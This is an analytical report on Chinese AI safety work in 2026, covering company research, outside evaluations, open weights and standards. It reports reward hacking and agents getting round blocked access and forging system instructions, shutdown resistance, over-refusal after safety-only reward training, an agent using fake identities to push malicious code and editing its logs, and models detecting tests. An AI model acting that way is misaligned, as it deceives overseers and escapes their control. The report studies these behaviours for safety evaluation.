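The best recent evidence on attitudes inside the companies comes from the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in the Asia Society collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), concluded that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical or biological misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. Developers already considered the rules a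 burden.

Graylin was reporting informal conversations, and he doesn't say how many companies they covered. Several of the people he met also argued that American limits on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe, because a company short of computing power will skimp on testing. The argument has some merit, since testing needs the same scarce chips as training. But Chinese companies also want the limits lifted for reasons other than safety, and more chips would do little for safety at a company that used them all to train a bigger model.

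Paul Triolo, another contributor, was more optimistic and described a major change in Chinese thinking about safety since the previous year's conference. But his most detailed examples came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and institutes in Beijing, so he and Graylin may both be right.

### Research at DeepSeek and Alibaba

Peer review was a major reason for DeepSeek's best-known safety disclosure. The paper that accompanied R1 in January 2025 contained very little about safety testing. When DeepSeek submitted a revised version to *Nature*, reviewers objected to the gap, and the version the journal published in September had a new section on safety.

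That section describes the risk control system around DeepSeek's own service. The system first compares a user's message with a list of keywords. If a word matches, the system sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with written instructions for judging the danger. V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer. This saves computation because most conversations never reach V3, but a dangerous request that contains none of the listed words won't reach it either.

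To test R1, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. It tested R1 with and without the risk control system, compared it with rival models, and also tried adding jailbreaks to the questions. R1 on its own gave unsafe answers to most of the jailbroken questions, but with the risk control system it did so for only a few percent. DeepSeek advised anyone else offering the model to build similar controls.

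In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a filter that others can download. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the filter, which comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Most filters label text as safe or unsafe, although reasonable people disagree about what counts as unsafe. The Qwen team added a third label, "controversial". To find examples, the team trained some classifiers with extra unsafe text, which made them strict, and others with extra safe text, which made them lenient. It labelled a text controversial if the strict classifiers classified it as unsafe and the lenient ones classified it as safe. An app for children can then block controversial text, while a service for doctors can allow it.

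One version of Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's safety filter, checks a complete request or answer, while another checks the text after every token, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Alibaba reported the best results to date on public tests of such filters in English, Chinese and other languages.

The team also tried using Qwen3Guard to train a small Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, by rewarding it whenever the filter judged an answer safe. The model learned to refuse too often, because refusing is the easiest way to be safe. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the model became safer and remained useful. Alibaba could put this kind of in-house research straight into a product, but an experiment on such a small model doesn't show that the company trains its largest models this way.

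Qwen3Guard's categories suggest how one tool can serve both compliance and frontier safety. They include violence, illegal acts, sexual content, self-harm, personal information, copyright and politically sensitive topics. Biological and chemical weapons, the main target of Anthropic's classifiers, don't have their own category.

### Agents that cheat

The Chinese companies' most candid work in 2026 concerns reward hacking. An example with invented figures shows why it is so persistent. A company trains a coding agent by rewarding it when its program passes a set of tests. Programs the agent writes itself pass 60% of the time, but solutions copied from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, pass 95% of the time. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so the agent increasingly copies. Engineers then block GitHub. If faking a message from the testing system works 70% of the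 time, it now earns more reward than honest work, and the agent will tend to do it if it ever discovers the trick.

Colville reviewed Chinese developers' technical papers from 2026 and found real cases of this at several companies. Xiaomi, Zhipu and DeepSeek reported agents that used network access to look for answers outside the test. DeepSeek gave the most detail. Its model found another way to reach GitHub after the company denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that early versions of Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". None of the companies reported an agent that broke out of a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside organisation's systems.

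In a June 2026 paper, "No silver bullet", Alibaba's Qwen team examined how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when an agent is optimised for long enough towards an imperfect objective, and so can't be patched like an ordinary bug. If that's right, a developer has to keep looking for new cheats for as long as it trains the agent. Fixing each one is still worthwhile, since an agent that cheats once in a thousand tasks is much more useful than one that cheats once in ten.

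Another Alibaba paper, from September, compared the company's Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers, though Qwen3.8 tried too. The researchers counted attempts but didn't measure whether they succeeded. Alibaba stands to benefit from a test in which a competitor does worst, although it also reported its own model's attempts.

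Companies have a reason to study this problem even without a regulator, because customers will notice if an agent copied answers during training instead of learning to program. They have less incentive to publish. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), said Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". Colville's comparison fits this. MiniMax, for example, wrote openly about models that cheated at mathematical proofs but didn't mention whether any had tried to leave a test environment.

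### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance has gone furthest in moving safety out of the compliance system. In October 2026, Seed, the unit that develops ByteDance's AI models, set up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*, which cites an internal email. ByteDance's Responsible AI team and part of its chat model team moved into the new department.

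The department's first concerns are agent safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It will write the specifications for how models should behave, build safety tests, carry out alignment training, develop safeguards and monitor risks. It also plans to work openly with outside researchers and testers. This remit covers most of the steps between a research finding and a released model, including training, which compliance departments normally get involved too late to influence.

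The reporting line helps with that, because Yan can take a problem to Wu, who runs model development, without having to persuade another division to care. But Wu is also responsible for producing competitive models, so a dispute over whether to delay one would go to someone with a strong interest in releasing it. ByteDance hasn't announced any rule that lets the department stop a launch.

The department began by recruiting ten researchers, mainly for posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. Accounts of their resources differ. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reported that Seed would give the team computing capacity comparable to its frontier-model teams'. In the recruitment post, as quoted in Spanish by IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, ByteDance promises resources and support in keeping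 with frontier-model research, which a small project could satisfy. Unlike OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, neither version includes a figure that ByteDance could later be held to.

Several outlets repeated the claim that Seed was the first Chinese frontier developer to create a separate safety and alignment department. Reuters attributed the claim to The Paper, and UDN introduced it with a phrase meaning "it is understood". None of the outlets supported it with a survey of other companies.

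The claim is plausible if it means the first department inside a company's model-building unit to cover both alignment and catastrophic risk, but the department was not China's first organised effort of this kind. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, already had a safety research programme. ByteDance itself had the Responsible AI team, so the new department is partly a promotion for people who were already there.

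It is early to look for results. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column from 1 December, credits five Chinese companies for recent safety measures, including Tencent for the system card of its Hy4 model. ByteDance isn't among them, but seven weeks is hardly enough time to hire ten researchers, let alone change a model. A better test will be whether ByteDance publishes a behaviour specification and the results of tests for dangerous abilities with its next major Seed model.

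In explaining the decision, Seed's staff argued that safety would determine whether companies could use models on a large scale. A business that lets an agent handle its email and payments needs to know that the agent will stay within its permissions, so ByteDance has a commercial reason to fund safety work on agents. It has less commercial reason to fund safety work on biological weapons, so the department's publications on that subject will be better evidence of its priorities.

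### Zhipu delays GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks of additional safety testing. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The base model was the same as GLM-5.2's, so all the improvement came from the later stages of training. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, collected the company's scores:

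| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting vulnerabilities) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (general work at a command line) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

The model got only a little better at finding weaknesses but far better at turning them into attacks. Zhipu's figures put it slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding them, and well behind both at exploiting them. The sixfold rise in the general score suggests why the company might have been surprised, because planning a long series of steps, running programs and recovering from errors are useful for both ordinary software work and hacking.

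Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms helped Zhipu with the testing, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). They used the model to find 2,436 confirmed vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of medium or high risk. This helps defenders, who can repair the flaws, and it's a clear case of university researchers working on a company's model around its release. But the testing measured what the model can do for people with good intentions. Zhipu would have needed people to attack the safeguards to learn whether they would stop a criminal.

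Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to iFeng's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Everyone else can download the model, retrain it and use it commercially. Zhipu also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Zhipu's precautions were temporary, while OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

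An in-house finding probably prompted the delay, since the scores Zhipu published support its explanation. Regulation may also have contributed. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as a ban on public release. The day before Zhipu's announcement, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described official thinking as moving towards free release for basic models, security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. A company facing the prospect of such rules would want to show that it could review its own model.

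Commercial interest explains the licence better than safety does. The licence requires a review for very large companies but not for small ones, although hackers are more likely to get access through a small, careless hosting firm than through a large one with its own security department. The clause makes it harder for the largest cloud companies to sell Zhipu's model in competition with Zhipu. The danger from a hacking tool depends more on who uses it than on how many people do, so the wider reach of big providers is a weak reason to review only them.

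Regulation had a clearer effect after the release. Zhipu had published a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 found, and said the list included only those already public. It later took the list down and announced that future findings would be published through state vulnerability databases. Colville links the change to Chinese rules on how companies disclose such flaws.

### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi

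Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by removing cyber-related material from its training data and reinforcement learning environments while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures.

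If the score is the share of tasks completed, the restricted model fails 19 percent of tasks, twice the unrestricted model's 9.5 percent. It still completes about nine tasks for every ten that the unrestricted model does, and it beats the previous Kimi. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures when it announced them.

This method suits open weights much better than a filter does, because the change comes with every download. It is also harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the missing skill has to be taught rather than just uncovered. But the modest drop in the score suggests that a good deal of the skill survived, presumably because much of it comes from general programming.

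Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, so as other companies' models get better at hacking, Moonshot can release a more dangerous model without breaking its rule. The strongest models are mostly closed and carry safeguards, so an open model slightly below the frontier could still give attackers capabilities they didn't have. The rule makes sense if attackers can get the stronger models anyway.

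A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data, trained a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters and tested it in a week, so if regulation influenced the training, it was more likely through the discussions reported in July. The company may also have acted for the reason it gave. The commercial cost was low, because most customers pay for programming and few need an agent that exploits vulnerabilities.

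### Alibaba keeps its best model closed

Alibaba made the most restrictive of these choices, and safety seems to have influenced it least. Thorbecke reports that the company announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. At the Shanghai conference, leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their weights and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision.

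Their account is hard to reconcile with the news that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba to discuss limits on foreign access. Graylin offers three possible explanations without choosing between them. The laboratory leaders may not have known about the policy, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the proposed limits may have been narrower than a general move to closed weights.

Alibaba's earlier behaviour favours the business explanation. It kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, about a year and a half before the reported meeting and well before anyone was seriously worried about a Qwen model's hacking skills. The company also runs a large cloud business, and withholding a model's weights means that customers have to come to Alibaba to use it, because competitors can't host the model and undercut Alibaba's price.

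Closing the model affects safety whatever Alibaba's motive. Alibaba can apply a filter to every user, update it the same day someone finds a jailbreak, and cut off users who misuse the service. Outside researchers lose the kind of access they have had to the open Qwen models. And because Alibaba closed the model for business reasons, it could reopen the model if those reasons changed, without first having to show that the model was safe to release.

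## Testing by outsiders before and after release

Third-party evaluation is the testing of a model by an organisation other than its developer. American developers often let outsiders test a leading model before release. Chinese outside testers have mostly tested models that were already public, but in autumn 2026 Tencent published outside tests of its new model, and DeepSeek paid for a test and promised not to change the findings. Outside testers can advise against a release, but the developer decides whether to go ahead.

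### How an outside test works

A developer may hire an outside tester, a government institute may arrange a test with the developer, or a tester may choose a publicly available model and test it with only the access the public has. In the first two cases, the two sides agree on what kind of access the tester will have.

| Access | What the tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests to the released model, as a paying customer can | The model's internal numbers, and often whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter |
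| Unreleased model | Find faults while the developer can still fix them | Often the final version, because training continues during the test |
| Safeguards removed | Measure what the model can do for someone who gets past the filters | How well the filters would have worked |
| Weights | Run, retrain and take apart the model without the developer watching | The training data and the earlier stages of training |

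These can overlap. A government institute might test an unreleased model with its filters off, for example.

The developer also sets the deadline for testing before a launch, usually a matter of weeks. That is a short time for testing agents, because one attempt at a long task can take many hours and a tester needs many attempts to tell whether a behavior is typical or happened by chance. Testers have no deadline after a launch, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are published.

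The agreement also determines what a tester may publish. It may let the tester publish everything, require the tester to let the developer check a draft for secrets, or require the tester to report its findings privately. These terms also affect the release, because managers can easily ignore private advice but would have to explain why they ignored a public warning.

### METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes

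METR, the American nonprofit, has unusually independent funding. It raised about $71 million in roughly six months from foundations and individuals, and took none of that money from the companies it tests, according to *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

But METR still depends on those companies for access. When it tested GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025, it could read the model's reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR disclosed this approval requirement and noted that it had not accepted one for its other published reports.

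Apollo Research, the British organisation that worked with OpenAI on covert rule-breaking, tests mainly for deception. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, said it had since dealt with the underlying problem, and released the finished model. Anthropic's own testers had seen similar behaviour, so Apollo may not have prompted the fix, but readers still learned of a serious fault in a version they could never have tested themselves. 新智元 describes outside test results as almost compulsory in the system cards of leading Western models by late 2026.

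Britain's AI Security Institute sometimes tests models with their safeguards removed. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute began on 25 July 2026. The institute ran several models a total of 122 times on two practice networks. As is standard in such tests, it gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' safety classifiers. In 10 of the runs, about 8 percent, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute recorded 19 incidents, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

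In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It looked up the project's code reviewers and used several false identities it had created to pressure them. When someone questioned the code, the agent edited the record of its earlier activity to look harmless. A reviewer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. An agent also left a public message offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its account.

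The institute emphasised that the public does not use the models under these conditions. It also concluded that danger now comes partly from agents that developers and testers run themselves, in internal research or with special access. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of one of the institute's test environments, although it didn't try to get into other companies' websites.

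Anthropic had found a related problem when it reviewed more than 140,000 cybersecurity evaluations. In three of them, Claude had reached the real internet and accessed the working systems of three organisations. Anthropic then announced that test environments must meet the same security standard as its other systems that run models. Outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced protections must now promise in writing to follow safety rules. These obligations are reasonable for anyone running a capable hacking agent with its filters off, but a small university group may find them hard to meet.

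The American government's institute, CAISI, needs nothing from the Chinese developers whose models it tests. America's AI Action Plan requires federal testing of frontier models from China, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. To evaluate DeepSeek V4, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first repeated DeepSeek's own test on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and got the result DeepSeek had reported. This made it less likely that poor scores on other tests came from a mistake in the set-up.

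### Evaluators inside the companies

A test in the last weeks before launch can miss the danger the British institute described, because a developer's employees may already have been using the model for months. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could watch for that danger throughout training. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

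It is unclear how far either company has carried this out. The value of the idea depends on terms that a short pledge leaves open. An evaluator who sees partly trained models and the logs of agents that employees are running could catch a problem long before METR or Apollo would normally see the model. But if the evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, outsiders would have little more information than they do now. An evaluator who spends every day with the company's staff may also come to see things their way. The same worry exists about the resident inspectors that banks and nuclear plants have had for decades, but those inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers.

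### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework

China has no close equivalent of the British institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represents the country in international discussions, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that in 2025 the association wasn't ready to do significant testing of its own. CAICT runs an official safety benchmark, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that it relies on companies to take part, and most of its published results don't identify the models.

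Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the broadest testing of frontier risks. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. The laboratory applied the framework to about 20 Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

For each danger, the testers consider the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat (which could be a criminal or the model itself), and the abilities that would make the harm possible. A model that is good at hacking poses less risk on a closed network with a few trained users than as an agent with internet access that anyone can rent. The laboratory tested seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion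 between AI systems.

Under the framework, crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger protections, and a developer should suspend development or use of a model that crosses a red line. No model crossed a red line in 2025. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

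The cyber result is out of date because the models tested were at least a year older than GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability surprised Zhipu itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's analysis in February 2026, but still six months before GLM-5.3. The red lines also don't bind anyone outside the laboratory.

The laboratory used Inspect, evaluation software that Britain's AI Security Institute developed, and CAISI used it for the agent tests of DeepSeek V4. Sharing this software makes it easier for testers in all three countries to rerun one another's tests. Their scores still aren't directly comparable, because the task, the number of attempts and the amount of computing an agent may use can change the result.

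### The Fudan-linked study and loss of control

In late 2026 a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models. Thorbecke writes that the laboratory found the basic building blocks of losing human control already present and measurable. *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) covers a study that Fudan researchers published on 25 November, probably the same one. It reports that models including DeepSeek's and Meta's could recognise that they were undergoing safety tests.

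How alarming the "building blocks" are depends on how they combine. A separate study, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), scores a model on several factors and multiplies the scores, on the theory that a model needs every factor to escape control.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 for carrying out long plans, 0.6 for pursuing aims its users don't share and 0.1 for evading monitoring (the numbers and the exact labels are invented). Multiplied together, the scores give 0.054. If a new version scores 0.5 for evading monitoring and is otherwise identical, the result rises to 0.27, five times as high, because the low score for evading monitoring had kept the other two from mattering much. On this view, a tester who finds some of the building blocks can conclude little until they have checked for the rest.

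The researchers compared these scores with how often models failed in four kinds of scenario, including one about covert scheming, and found a correlation of 0.57. If that is an ordinary linear correlation, the scores account for about a third of the variation in failures. This would help a tester decide which models to examine first, but the correlation is far too weak to show that any one of them is safe. When the researchers assessed 13 frontier models, they found that risk also depended on how well a model could evade monitoring, which affected how readily its capability led to a failure of control.

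### Two tests of DeepSeek's models

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company whose core members come from Tsinghua, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 without an invitation. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's paid public API. DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October and the tests ran from 4 to 25 October, so Fangcun had at most nine days with it and presumably spent the earlier days on the older models it used for comparison.

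The new model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. In one test, the model received a warning that software was about to shut it down, and it disabled the software in 39 percent of attempts. When its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in 2 percent.

The large drop suggests that the model usually treated the shutdown as one more obstacle to finishing its job, and that a plain instruction was enough to change this. A business can add such an instruction today, but only if it anticipates the problem, and 2 percent is still 20 times in a thousand shutdowns. Plain instructions also failed in a longer test, in which the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told to leave that program alone.

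Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the results reflected problems common to large models, not specific to DeepSeek. His claim is partly supported by Fangcun's finding that the DeepSeek model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Li, who runs a third-party tester himself, also argued that the industry needs more of them. Dong Yinpeng, the company's chief scientist, co-wrote RealSafe-R1, the Tsinghua paper on retraining DeepSeek's smaller models to refuse more requests. He argues that alignment during training isn't enough and that agents need outside monitoring while they work.

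DeepSeek commissioned a test of V4 Pro, its most advanced model, from Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped write the Shanghai framework. DeepSeek paid for the test but agreed not to review, change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Formally, Concordia AI had more freedom to publish than METR did with GPT-5. But a paid tester that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

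Concordia AI tested for five kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It found that DeepSeek's model had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, and that it sometimes resisted being shut down. The version released in August was substantially safer than the April version, but Concordia AI warned that the improvement depended on safeguards that a skilled user could get around.

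Concordia AI published these findings at the end of November, about three months after DeepSeek released the version tested. That was too late to help anyone deciding in August whether to adopt it, and nothing suggests that an outside test caused the improvement since April. The findings could still influence the next model. There is now a public record of DeepSeek's model resisting shutdown, and customers can ask the company what it has done about the problem.

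### Tencent's Hy4 system card

Tencent went further and included outside tests in its own system card. It launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026, initially without the weights, and said it would release the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026).

At first, the public had only Tencent's account of its own tests of Hy4. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company's security specialists had found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. Tencent also said the model couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The company had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems.

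Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November with a safety evaluation card, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Thorbecke describes an 81-page system card with independent tests of frontier risks and credits Tencent as the first major Chinese AI company to publish one. Metro Libre names the testers as Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, and Fangcun. Within weeks, Fangcun had tested one company's model uninvited and another's as a partner. If it publishes future tests of both companies' models, readers will be able to see whether it is more lenient with its partner.

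Tencent sensibly let people use Hy4 through its own service for 16 days before they could download it. During that time it could have added a filter or withdrawn the model if a tester had found something serious. But Tencent announced the release of the weights before the public had seen any outside results. The testers may have already reported to the company, or it may have decided to go ahead whatever they found. Tencent could settle this in a future card by giving the date each tester got access and listing what it changed as a result of the testing.

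Hy4's licence has few limits and lets anyone use the weights commercially and modify them for free. Alice and Fangcun's tests of the original model, however careful, therefore cannot show for certain how a version retrained by someone else will behave.

### Models that notice the test

Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they may behave differently when tested. This is a problem for all these testers, and better contracts won't solve it.

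Apollo Research found that 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra included a stated suspicion of being tested, compared with 27.7 percent for its predecessor. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that a research laboratory had found Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months. The reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional.

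Fangcun's results suggest that testers can learn more by hiding a safety dilemma inside ordinary work. Models showed awareness of the test 77 to 95 percent of the time when a task contained an obvious dilemma, and 25 to 67 percent of the time when Fangcun presented the task as ordinary engineering or research. Some models therefore still noticed often. These counts also include only suspicions that a model put into words, and a model could be influenced by one it never wrote down.

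Tests can understate or overstate the danger if a model suspects it is being tested. People usually assume that the model will behave better because it knows someone is watching, but a model that thinks it is in an exercise may also attack a target that it would leave alone if it knew the target was real. Anthropic says that in its three incidents, Claude believed that everything it first encountered was part of a simulation. The 39 percent in Fangcun's shutdown test could therefore be too low or too high, and repeating the same test wouldn't show which.

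Access to a model's weights helps outside testers because they can try suppressing the internal patterns connected with recognising a test, as Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can't do this through the public interface.

### Open weights and the problem of recall

One of the better arguments for open weights, which Li also makes in the Global Times interview, is that outsiders can test a model without its developer's permission. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without asking the company, which had strong reasons to refuse an American government institute, and no contract restricted what CAISI published. Because it ran earlier DeepSeek models on its own machines in 2025, it could also tell that their political censorship came at least partly from the weights and not just from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

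The argument is weaker in practice because running the largest models takes expensive chips, which CAISI could rent but many university groups can't, and because outsiders don't always use the access they have. Flash-1017 is an open-weight model, yet Fangcun tested it through the public interface, where it could observe the model's behaviour but not its internals. Fangcun may have wanted to test the service that customers use, or to avoid the cost of renting chips, but the open weights gave it no advantage in that study over someone testing Claude.

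Outsiders can test closed models as well as open ones. In December 2026 the American start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers both, with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. Gray Swan pays for the tests itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But it isn't fully independent, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. In the first results, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of reward hacking. Kolter's role doesn't make that result wrong, and Google's models came first on another test, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the reward hacking test.

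The main objection to relying on scrutiny after release is that nobody can recall an open model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* raised this objection in December 2025, when DeepSeek released its V3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests. The article said V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but warned that some later model would be, and that people would find out only after thousands had downloaded it. Something similar had already happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually withdrawn from its official home, but copies still circulate.

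The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no developer can enforce a safeguard once people have a model's weights. Concordia AI's warning about V4 Pro is one example. Outside testers and criminals have the same access to the weights, so criminals can exploit a fault before testers report it.

How much it matters that a fault is found only after an open model's release depends on the fault. If the model tends to flatter its users or invent court cases, late discovery is tolerable, because businesses can switch to a corrected version and most will want to. If it can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, late discovery is close to useless, because the people who most want the faulty version will keep it. Open weights therefore help researchers study ordinary misbehaviour and improve the next model, but releasing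 them is a poor way to find out whether a model is safe to publish.

A developer can get much of the benefit without the risk by giving the weights to a few outsiders in confidence before releasing them to everyone. Testers could then look inside the model, retrain it as an attacker would and measure what it can do without its refusals, while the developer could still hold it back. Tencent waited 16 days between launching Hy4 and publishing its weights, and Zhipu waited two weeks with GLM-5.3, so both have accepted a delay of about the right length. Two weeks is short for testing long agent tasks, and the developer would still decide whether to release the weights. Letting testers publish their advice before the release would help.

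## Government rules and standards as a route from research to practice

Unlike outside testers, who can only advise developers, regulators can keep a product off the market. Chinese regulators already use this power on chatbots, mainly over prohibited content. They don't yet use it over severe risks, although Chinese academics and state laboratories have helped get those risks into official documents. European and American lawmakers have mostly required developers to write safety plans like those some companies had already written for themselves.

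### How a Chinese document becomes a duty

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes most of China's AI safety standards under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Most are voluntary. In national standards, the prefix GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z guidance. The seven GB/Z 185 standards of May 2026, for example, describe how AI agents should identify themselves to one another. More than 70 organisations worked on them, but companies can ignore them, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026).

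A voluntary document becomes compulsory in practice when a regulator uses it to decide whether a company gets something it needs. Since 15 August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could sway opinion has needed a security assessment and a registration. In February 2024 TC260 published the accompanying test in the standard CSET translated, which lists more than 30 risks. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of harmless ones.

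Suppose a chatbot gives 880 acceptable answers out of 1,000. It fails, so the engineers tighten the filter. If it then refuses 20 of 300 harmless questions, or 6.7 percent, it fails again for refusing too many. The company has to keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes both tests.

This gives the regulator power over releases. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Chinese companies delayed chatbots for months in 2023 while officials finished the rules. Since 15 July 2026, services that offer continuous emotional companionship have had their own binding rules, which also require security assessments and algorithm filings, according to People's Daily Online's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

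But registration applies only to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model, let its employees use it and publish the weights without registering anything.

### Zhou Bowen's route from the laboratory to the standards committee

Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and since March 2026 he has also chaired WG9, TC260's new working group on AI safety. A group that also covered subjects such as quantum computing previously handled most of the committee's AI safety work. AI Safety in China reports that at WG9's first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and raised the possibility of countries recognising one another's test results.

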